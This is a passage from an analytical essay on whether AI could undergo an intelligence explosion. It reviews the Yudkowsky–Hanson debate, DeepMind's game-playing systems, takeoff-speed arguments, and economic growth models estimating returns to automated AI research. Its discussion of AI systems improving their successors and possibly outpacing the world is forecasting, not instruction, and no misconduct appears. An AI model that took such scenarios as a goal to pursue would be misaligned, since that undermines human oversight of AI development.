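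This assumes that learning about one premise doesn't change the others, which may be wrong. A simple design has few parts to improve. If the transformer is already close to the best simple design, the first premise is more likely to be true and the last two are less likely. Most published changes to the transformer have had poor results, which fits this possibility but would also fit if people had looked in the wrong places.

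### Insights or accumulated content

Much of the argument goes back to a debate that began in 2008 between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research. One of their examples was UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Yudkowsky said that to convince an investor the plan had even a tiny chance, the company would need something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains.

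Yudkowsky thought that AI could be such an invention. According to the quotations in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expected that about ten insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. His main evidence was the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but he attributed most of the gap to better algorithms.

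Hanson attributed human success mainly to content, the knowledge people have accumulated since they acquired language. In his view, people with somewhat better brains would still lose to everyone else if they were left in a forest without that knowledge. He expected AI to need thousands of small insights and many specialized tools. Different companies would develop and trade these, so no single project could outgrow the rest of the world.

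In this debate, "architecture" means the whole learning method, including the training procedure, not just the network's layout. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes a post in which Hanson says he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. The switch to attention in language modelling is now probably a counterexample, but nearly all the other changes that Gundlach's group tested fit Hanson's experience.

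### The Atari player

Yudkowsky later pointed to two systems from the London company DeepMind as evidence for his side. The first learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. In the version DeepMind published in 2015, a convolutional network receives the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one number for each possible action. Each number estimates the total future reward for taking that action and playing well afterwards.

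Nobody tells the network the right numbers, so it learns from its own later estimates. After action *a* in situation *s*, the program observes the reward *r* and the next situation *s′*, and training moves the estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the network values a move at 5, the move earns 1 point, and the best action in the next situation also has a value of 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and the estimate rises a little. Over millions of such steps, information about rewards spreads backwards to the moves that led to them.

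DeepMind used the same architecture and settings for 49 games. On 29 of them, the system reached more than 75 percent of a professional tester's score. It learned each game from new random weights, so the games shared a design but not a trained network.

Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that DeepMind's Atari player was an example of what Hanson called "architecture" and Yudkowsky called "insight". He said that DeepMind had ignored all existing expertise because its general method could recreate that expertise from scratch, and that companies had not built separate players for different games and traded parts.

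Tomasik, who expects gradual progress, agrees that a new general tool sometimes makes many specialized ones obsolete at once, but he has two objections. The first is that hardly anyone had tried to build strong players for most of these games, and when people did try, specialization helped. DeepMind's player was below human level at Ms. Pac-Man, and in 2017 researchers at Microsoft beat the game by working only on that game. They divided it among more than 150 small agents, each handling something such as one pellet or one ghost. This design looks much more like Hanson's picture of intelligence than Yudkowsky's.

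The other objection is that the general method had gaps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down ladders, cross a rope and avoid a skull to reach a key, which earns the first points. A beginner who presses buttons at random almost never gets there, so every target in the formula is zero and the player has nothing to learn from. DeepMind's player scored zero percent of the human level. Researchers later made progress by adding rewards for "curiosity", and RMIT University's *Atari master* describes a 2019 method that identified sub-goals in the game ten times as fast as DeepMind's. Tomasik sees the curiosity reward as an example of the small tweaks by which AI usually advances.

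### AlphaGo Zero

The second case was the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from games between strong human players. It used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It started with only the rules and used a single network, which takes a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win.

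Training depends on a search that plays better than the network alone. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, guided by *p* and *v*, and records the share π of them that begin with each move. It then plays the game to the end against itself and records the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$L = (z-v)^2 - \sum_{\text{moves}} \pi \ln p$$

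If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 but the search spends 60 percent of its effort on that move, training pushes that probability towards 0.6. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better targets.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's specialized AI chips while the older version used 48. Four chips were enough for playing the match, but training requires far more. DeepMind used 5,000 chips just to generate practice games for AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero.

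AlphaGo Zero's network was a ResNet, one of the designs for photographs that had also worked on sound. In DeepMind's own comparison, replacing an ordinary convolutional network with a ResNet added more than 600 points to the playing strength. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 percent of the time. Combining the two networks into one added roughly another 600 points. Both are small design changes, and the ResNet came from another field, so AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for the second premise as well as the first.

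It bears much less on the other three. The loop between network and search resembles self-improvement, but it changed only the network's weights. People designed the network's architecture, the search and the loss, and these stayed the same however well the program played.

### One more tool, or a new kind of evidence

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's result as evidence for his side of the debate. Players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without any of it. One laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple system, without trading with others for specialized parts. In about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, so Yudkowsky concluded that a very fast rise doesn't require self-improvement. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system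 in which a program can practise against itself, but replied that people also had all the information they needed and still took centuries.

Hanson replied that same month that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero added one more, and he had never claimed that people had found them all. He claimed that most problems require complicated combinations of simple tools, and that managing this complexity is the main difficulty in large software. An individual tool's design may matter a great deal, but in a big system it matters much less than the details. A team that found the last missing tool would have an enormous advantage only if a few obvious combinations could then do almost any job, which he doubted.

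A commenter on his post objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of tools with a simpler one and improved the results, rather than just adding a tool. This seems right for Go, and it is the strongest point against Hanson's reply. But it doesn't show whether the same can happen in a task as varied as running a company or a research programme.

Two years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson's view had changed little. He accepted that AlphaGo was a "lump", an unusually large step by one team, but thought that computing had produced similar lumps for 70 years. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements and an occasional big one. Locomotive performance, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total. He said that more examples of single innovations that greatly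 improved a system could change his view, as could evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

Tomasik thinks DeepMind could overtake its competitors in Go mainly because Go is simple. The whole board is visible, and a network can have one output for every legal move. In the real world, even writing a text of 49 upper- and lower-case letters means choosing among about 10⁸⁴ possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Google DeepMind’s new Video Game AI*, Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, had made a similar point about the Atari player, arguing that learning independently in a very constrained world may not be the same problem as learning in a big, messy one.

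Language models have since got around part of this difficulty by writing text one token at a time, so that each step is a choice from a fixed list, much like a move in a board game. The number of possible actions was therefore less of an obstacle than Tomasik thought. His other example has held up better. He wrote that no small system would reproduce the data and tuning behind Google search, so AI would have to use search as an outside service, and today's language models often do.

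### Later game-playing systems

DeepMind extended the method within two months. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes AlphaZero as an algorithm that needs only the rules of a two-player strategy game and a great deal of hardware. AlphaZero learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with new weights for each game, and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

The hardware may explain part of that victory. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called gjm, who had doubted that the approach would suit chess, estimated after the match that AlphaZero's chips had about 5,000 times the processing power that Stockfish used. If every doubling of speed is worth 20 rating points, that much extra power would give Stockfish about 240 points. It could then expect to score 80 percent against its old self, slightly better than AlphaZero had done. By this rough estimate, faster conventional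 search might have done as well as the neural network. Clearer evidence that neural networks help came in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small one and the program became considerably stronger on ordinary computers.

MuZero, from 2019, learned to play without being given the rules, by learning to predict the consequences of its moves. The same method reached top results in Go, chess, shogi and the Atari games. This is the best example in game playing of a single design handling a wider range of tasks over time.

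Other systems became more elaborate. In 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought this probably met a milestone from a 2016 survey of AI researchers: outperforming professional testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. Like the 2015 player, Agent57 estimated the value of each action, but it also had a memory, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and a controller that decided how much to explore. Additions of this kind, which Tomasik describes, closed the last gaps in the general method.

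Systems for more complicated games also went back to using human knowledge. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating recorded human games. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says the same of OpenAI's player for Dota 2, a team battle game, but this appears to be a mistake. That system started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, although people had designed extra rewards for intermediate successes and scripted some of its decisions. Games with partial information and a complicated world therefore don't always require human examples, but both projects needed far more manual design than AlphaGo Zero.

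### Bottlenecks and continuous progress

A month after AlphaGo Zero, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued mainly that intelligence is always specialized for a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from tools and knowledge outside their brains, so improving one brain or one program wouldn't improve problem-solving very much. Science already uses its own results to improve itself, yet he thought it advances at a roughly steady pace despite vastly more people and better instruments. In a sentence Tomasik quotes, Chollet adds that when one part of a system improves itself, "other parts of the system will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks".

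Yudkowsky answered the following month. He rejected the claim that general intelligence can't exist, which rested partly on reasons related to the no-free-lunch theorem. He replied that the real world is highly ordered, and a learner needs to handle only problems that occur in it. He also argued that culture can't explain human ability without a difference in brains, because chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn science. He thought the history of science was a poor guide to an intelligence explosion because the brains doing the research stayed the same throughout, whereas in an intelligence explosion the researchers themselves would improve.

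Later evidence mostly favours Yudkowsky on whether general learners are possible. Goldblum and colleagues gave the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem a firmer mathematical basis, and the transformer has since worked in many fields. But generality doesn't rebut the point about bottlenecks. If waiting for training runs takes a fifth of a project's time, doing everything else instantly makes the project only five times as fast.

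Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up a different part of Hanson's case in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes the post as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy without a sudden jump from modest to overwhelming ability. He thinks that before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the world.

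Christiano counts progress as slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow case would require growth of about 19 percent a year for four years, several times the usual rate.

This requires an answer to Yudkowsky's example of humans and chimpanzees, where a small change seems to have had huge effects. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build technology, so that ability could increase suddenly once it became useful, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every stage. Someone who accepts this answer can still accept all five premises, but would expect years of visible acceleration before the most dramatic changes.

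Christiano and Yudkowsky later argued over EfficientZero, a 2021 system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, compared with 38 days for the 2015 system. In a conversation published that year, Yudkowsky suggested that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view for the most general part of AI research. Christiano had already attributed the jump in Go to how little had been invested in the problem before, and the same explanation could apply here. If that explanation is right, sudden jumps should become rarer as more money goes into a field, though a general design could still cause them in fields that few people work on.

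### Does capability grow without complexity?

In the discussion under Hanson's reply, someone asked what evidence would convince those who shared his view that an explosion was coming after all. One reader, who was unsure but found Hanson's model more convincing than Yudkowsky's, suggested a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Another participant called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence. Hanson's post had proposed much the same standard in general terms, saying that the best evidence about whether broad, powerful systems need complexity is how complex such systems turn out to be.

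The evidence from the first nine years is hard to score because people disagree about what to count. A program with many special-purpose parts is clearly more complex than one with a single repeated part, but a learning program also absorbs complexity from its training data. One participant noted that if data never counted, any program could be made to look simple by calling it data for the computer that runs it. By this reasoning, games that a system plays against itself add the least complexity, because the rules of the game are enough to generate them.

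AlphaGo Zero passes the test whether or not the data are counted, but language models pass only if the data are excluded. Their core is a stack of nearly identical layers, which replaced the parsers, phrase tables and pronunciation dictionaries of earlier systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, commented under Yudkowsky's post that GPT-2 and GPT-3 followed AlphaGo Zero's pattern. They combined a standard transformer with a lot of compute, outperformed many specialized algorithms, and improved mainly because OpenAI made them bigger.

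The work around this core has become much more complicated. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that the report on Google's PaLM 2 language model credits 18 people for work on the data, more than it credits for the architecture. It also cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described GPT-4's improvements over GPT-3 as hundreds of little things. Since then, developers have added stages of reinforcement learning, classifiers that filter web pages, separate encoders for pictures and sound, and carefully measured mixtures of all these data. Patel and Han's results suggest that the work on data, at least, matters.

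Another comment in the same discussion suggests a stricter version of the test. If the trend is real, simplification should continue at higher levels, and systems should eventually learn whatever people adjust by hand. There are some signs of this. Classifiers now choose training text that Reddit users once chose by voting, and in Shukor's experiments, networks divided their experts between text and pictures better than a fixed rule did. But each time, researchers found something new to adjust. On present evidence, the whole process of producing a model has become more complex, even though the simple cores have become more capable.

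This result is stronger evidence against a sudden jump than against an intelligence explosion. One small team or one AI system might leave everyone else behind if progress depends on a few insights that it could find first. If progress depends instead on thousands of adjustments to data, training and code, a lone genius has less of an advantage, but many copies of a moderately good AI researcher could work on them in parallel. Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but disputed that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world.

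### Whose predictions held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, from 2023, went through about 700 pages of the debate and its sequels and scored the predictions on which there was already some evidence:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | yes | no | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | copies, slightly more likely | AI | Yudkowsky |
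| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | yes, once designs become standard | no | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system help others? | yes | rarely | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | no | yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | yes | much less, with the right architecture | unclear |

The overall verdict was that Hanson had done a little better. The fourth row matters most for the argument from generality. When nearly everyone uses transformers, an improvement can spread to many tasks, which supports the second premise, but it can also spread to every competitor. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to have incompatible designs, so that one system's improvements would not transfer to others. A shared architecture helps the whole field accelerate, which makes it harder for one project to get far ahead unless that project keeps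 its methods secret.

Several commenters disputed the scores. One argued that language models can hardly exchange knowledge, because developers usually train each new one from scratch. Others replied that a model can learn from another's outputs, and that researchers had connected vision and language models with very little extra training. Another complaint was that the fourth row misread Yudkowsky, who may have meant improvements in how a particular system thinks. Such improvements would be in the system's weights, and a weight change that helps one network is usually useless to another.

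Kaplan's case for algorithms makes the verdict on compute look less one-sided than it did in 2023, but nothing has come close to Yudkowsky's estimate that a 2008 desktop computer could run a human-level mind. The last row has also changed. Reinforcement learning lets models improve through practice instead of imitation, as AlphaGo Zero did, but they still start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

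In 2017, Yudkowsky judged that reality had turned out more extreme than his position, and even further from Hanson's than his own was. One commenter credited Yudkowsky with being right about very general architectures and AI arriving soon, and Hanson with being right about compute, huge investments and large projects that sell their products to the world.

A participant in another discussion argued that deep learning contradicted both Hanson and Yudkowsky in different ways, rather than falling somewhere between their positions. This view fits the technical evidence best. Hanson had expected programs that could use Cyc's hand-coded facts well before any that could learn from ordinary writing, and he underestimated how much a single simple design could do. Yudkowsky was right about the design but expected insight to replace accumulated knowledge and large amounts of hardware. The systems that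 succeeded are simple, general learners trained on more human text than anyone could read in a lifetime, by companies that spend billions of dollars on chips.

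## When a loop of AI improving AI speeds up, and when it fades

The last premise of the argument compares how fast AI's research ability grows with how fast new improvements become harder to find. A standard economic model of innovation makes this comparison precise, and several groups have recently applied it to AI. They usually hold the stock of chips fixed. New software can start doing research almost as soon as it exists, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction, so the fastest loop would run on software alone. If progress in such a loop keeps accelerating, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

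### A loop measured in papers

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organization Forethought, introduces the problem with a toy model. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, so progress fades.

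If the doublings require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so even an endless series would take only eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two from one doubling to the next.

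### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the general version in 1995, for whole economies:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

For AI, *A* is software efficiency, *E* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

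$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If β is 1 and effort stays the same, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate.

While people do the research, they can keep growth steady by hiring. If effort grows at the rate *g*ₑ and efficiency at the rate *g*ₐ, the first factor pushes growth up at the rate λ*g*ₑ and the second pulls it down at the rate β*g*ₐ. The two cancel when

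$$\frac{g_A}{g_E} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = r$$

This ratio is the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

Full automation closes the loop. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort becomes proportional to efficiency, *E* = *kA*. The growth rate is then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}, \qquad c = \delta k^{\lambda}$$

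The growth rate of *A* rises as *A* rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2 to the power β − λ. With β set to 1, an *r* of 1.2 gives a factor of 0.87, so each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. An *r* of 0.8 gives 1.15, so each takes 15 percent longer. All times in the table are multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

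| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together (about 1,000-fold) | First twenty together (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 | 20 | 101 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first. This can't happen, since a program can't do useful work with less than one arithmetic operation. Long before that point, *r* would fall below 1 as the best improvements ran out. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that software could still become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient after full automation. At an *r* of 1.2, a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings, would take about 7.2 times as long as the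 first doubling. So if *r* stayed at 1.2 until the limit was near, there would still be an explosion, though a finite one.

A loop that fades can still produce large gains first. If the first doubling took a month, the case with *r* at 0.8 would produce seven doublings, a 128-fold gain, in 11 months. Whether *r* is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast the next year is.

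The speed of an explosion also depends on λ and β separately. If *r* is 1.2 and λ, rather than β, is set to 1, each doubling takes only 11 percent less time than the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes 9.2 times as long as the first.

### Estimates of r

Because *r* is a ratio of two growth rates, researchers can estimate it from the years when people did the work. In a rough example from Forethought, the typical family of computer algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. This suggests an *r* of about 4, though Eth and Davidson are especially cautious about this figure. Their overall guess for AI software, which includes new capabilities as well as efficiency, is 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stops growing.

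Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The value for language models is 1.89, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

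The data behind these numbers are limited. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each subfield. For results, they had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each subfield, with no record of how it changed from year to year. Subfields also share designs, which makes effort harder to count. Transformers, for example, use shortcuts around their layers, an idea that owes much to work on vision, and a count of language papers leaves out that work. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would show slower growth in effort and therefore a higher *r*.

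Other problems probably make the estimates too high. Some of the measured progress came from improvements that help more at larger scale, and these would help less if the stock of chips were fixed. The estimates also measure how little compute developers need to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on how much compute each one needs to run.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used the central values to calculate how progress would speed up if nothing else slowed it. Their group includes academics and staff of AI companies, among them Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, progress is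 ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take five weeks.

However, a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though they should get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope the ratio is more reliable than its two parts. If we keep the same *r* but lower λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is a modest change, and the bigger uncertainty is whether the model applies at all. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

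### Chips for experiments

AIs that do research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could already run the equivalent of two million to 200 million human researchers, if an expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than current models. Each AI researcher would have far less compute for testing ideas than a human researcher has now.

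How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of labour to compute changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research output however many researchers there are.

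Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers. When they counted all research compute, it was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, it was −0.10. A negative value makes little economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions. Data from four companies can't settle which assumption is right.

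Values between these extremes still matter. Suppose research output depends on compute *K* and labour *L* as

$$F = \big(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

with ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83. As *L* grows without limit, the second term disappears and *F* approaches 2⁵ = 32 times *K*. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post, uses a formula of this type and concludes that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. That would be an enormous change, but it is a ceiling. Once research output stopped rising, harder ideas would slow progress down again.

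Ho and Whitfill also tried an elasticity of exactly 1, where more labour always helps but counts only in proportion to its share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill put the share of compute at two thirds, which leaves one third for labour, so they divide *r* by three. The range falls from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63, and the loop fades in all three subfields.

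Forethought mainly replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size, so the number of possible experiments grows along with the workforce. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments may be enough in many cases, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

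The first part of this reply fails if experiments have to stay close to the size of the largest training run. Greater efficiency then lets the same chips train a more capable model, but a full-size test still takes all of them. Results on the transformer give some support to both sides, since Gundlach's group could see its advantage over LSTMs in very small networks, but the advantage grew with scale. Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test that gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compares how much they discover.

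### Data and feedback

Data could be a separate limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Patel and Han found that better text contributed more than better training recipes. This makes the data limit look serious, because a loop that improves only the architecture would miss the larger source of gains.

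AI can also improve training data by filtering text, writing practice problems and checking the answers. This kind of practice suits AI research fairly well, because a computer can check many of the results quickly. It suits biology less, because cells take time to grow and laboratory results are noisy. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce excellent AI researchers some time before equally good biologists.

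### Tasks that resist automation

The growth model assumes that AI can already do every research task and that only the number of AI researchers changes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that, if numbers can always replace ability, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

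Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. The returns for each are the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold everything up. Suppose *L* human researchers do all the tasks that AI can't, and AI does a share α of the tasks with unlimited compute. Total research capacity then can't exceed

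$$\bar R = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. With Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, and automating nine tenths allows about 370-fold. With σ at zero, the second figure drops to tenfold. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to spread over more and more tasks, and harder ideas eventually slow them down.

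Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. The evaluation organization METR found that this horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates how research work is distributed over short and long tasks, and calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software and calculates returns of 3.45. The distribution of long tasks is a weak point because the central estimate comes from only 15 tasks of more than four hours. Including tasks down to one hour cuts the key exponent from 1.31 to 0.52 and the returns to about 1.4.

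Efficiency is the closer case. Research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff, with both rates on a logarithmic scale. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, and the last column gives the returns using each estimate alone.

| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | Returns |
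|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute for training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute for training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average of the returns is 1.07, just above the threshold. The first row measures the right quantity, the cost of running a model, but covers only a few models over a short period. The last row, which is far below the threshold for an explosion, would be the most relevant if progress on fixed chips lost every gain that comes from growing compute.

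Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. In 49 percent of them, both returns were above 1, so an explosion followed. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37 percent, only the efficiency return in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. He warns that the 49 percent summarizes how the published evidence is spread around the threshold and isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, never reaches full automation, and counts superhuman judgement about which ideas to pursue only as greater efficiency.

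Chan and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about this friction. They cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of research on both software and chips leads to explosive growth, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. But they know of no data on which research tasks will take longest to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### The time each generation takes

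Large training runs can take three months or more, so an AI with a good idea for improving its successor must still wait for the successor to be trained. The growth model does not include this delay because efficiency in the model rises continuously.

The philosopher Toby Ord studies the effect of such delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Suppose it is always three months, and each generation squares the previous one's score on some measure of ability. A score of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, and reaches 10¹⁶ after a year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the score is finite on any date because only finitely many generations have finished by then. Now suppose that each generation adds a single point but takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many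 generations finish within two years, and the score grows past any limit. So the growth model reaches infinity by a finite date only if the loop keeps getting shorter without end, however large the improvement in each loop.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. If AI systems doing research took two years to double the speed of the chips they ran on, the next doubling would take them one year, the one after that six months, and the whole series four years.

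Generation times can fall. In Forethought's example, developers with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. They could also improve an existing model with further reinforcement learning or better tools instead of training a new one from scratch. Ord doubts that any of this could bring the generation time close to zero, because the quickest improvements, such as rewriting the program around a fixed model, probably run out soon.

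He finds it plausible instead that growth starts at today's exponential rate and speeds up as AI takes over the research and the generation time falls. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth would settle into a new, much faster exponential, then level off when the improvements run out. An explosion confined to neural networks could end at the limit of that family of designs, and even the best possible neural network might be well below what some other method could achieve with the same compute.

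In Ord's analysis, a value of *r* above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but whether growth heads for infinity depends on the whole future path of improvements and generation times. An observer who saw monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 couldn't tell whether it was heading there. For many practical purposes the difference hardly matters. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old speed.

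### What a general architecture changes in the model

A general architecture could help the loop by increasing the share of research tasks that AI can do, because developers don't need a new kind of network for each of reading papers, writing code and interpreting measurements. It may also make each discovery more useful, because an improvement to a shared design can help with many kinds of task. In the growth model, these effects would increase the constant δ, which shortens every doubling of efficiency by the same factor. If each doubling took 15 percent longer than the one before with the smaller δ, it would still do so with the larger one.

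Generality doesn't determine λ or β, and so doesn't determine *r*. λ and β depend on how well AI researchers can divide up the work and on how many good ideas remain, and neither can be inferred from a network's ability to learn many kinds of task. Vision and language now use much the same networks, yet Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* are 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language. The intervals are wide, so the true values could be equal.

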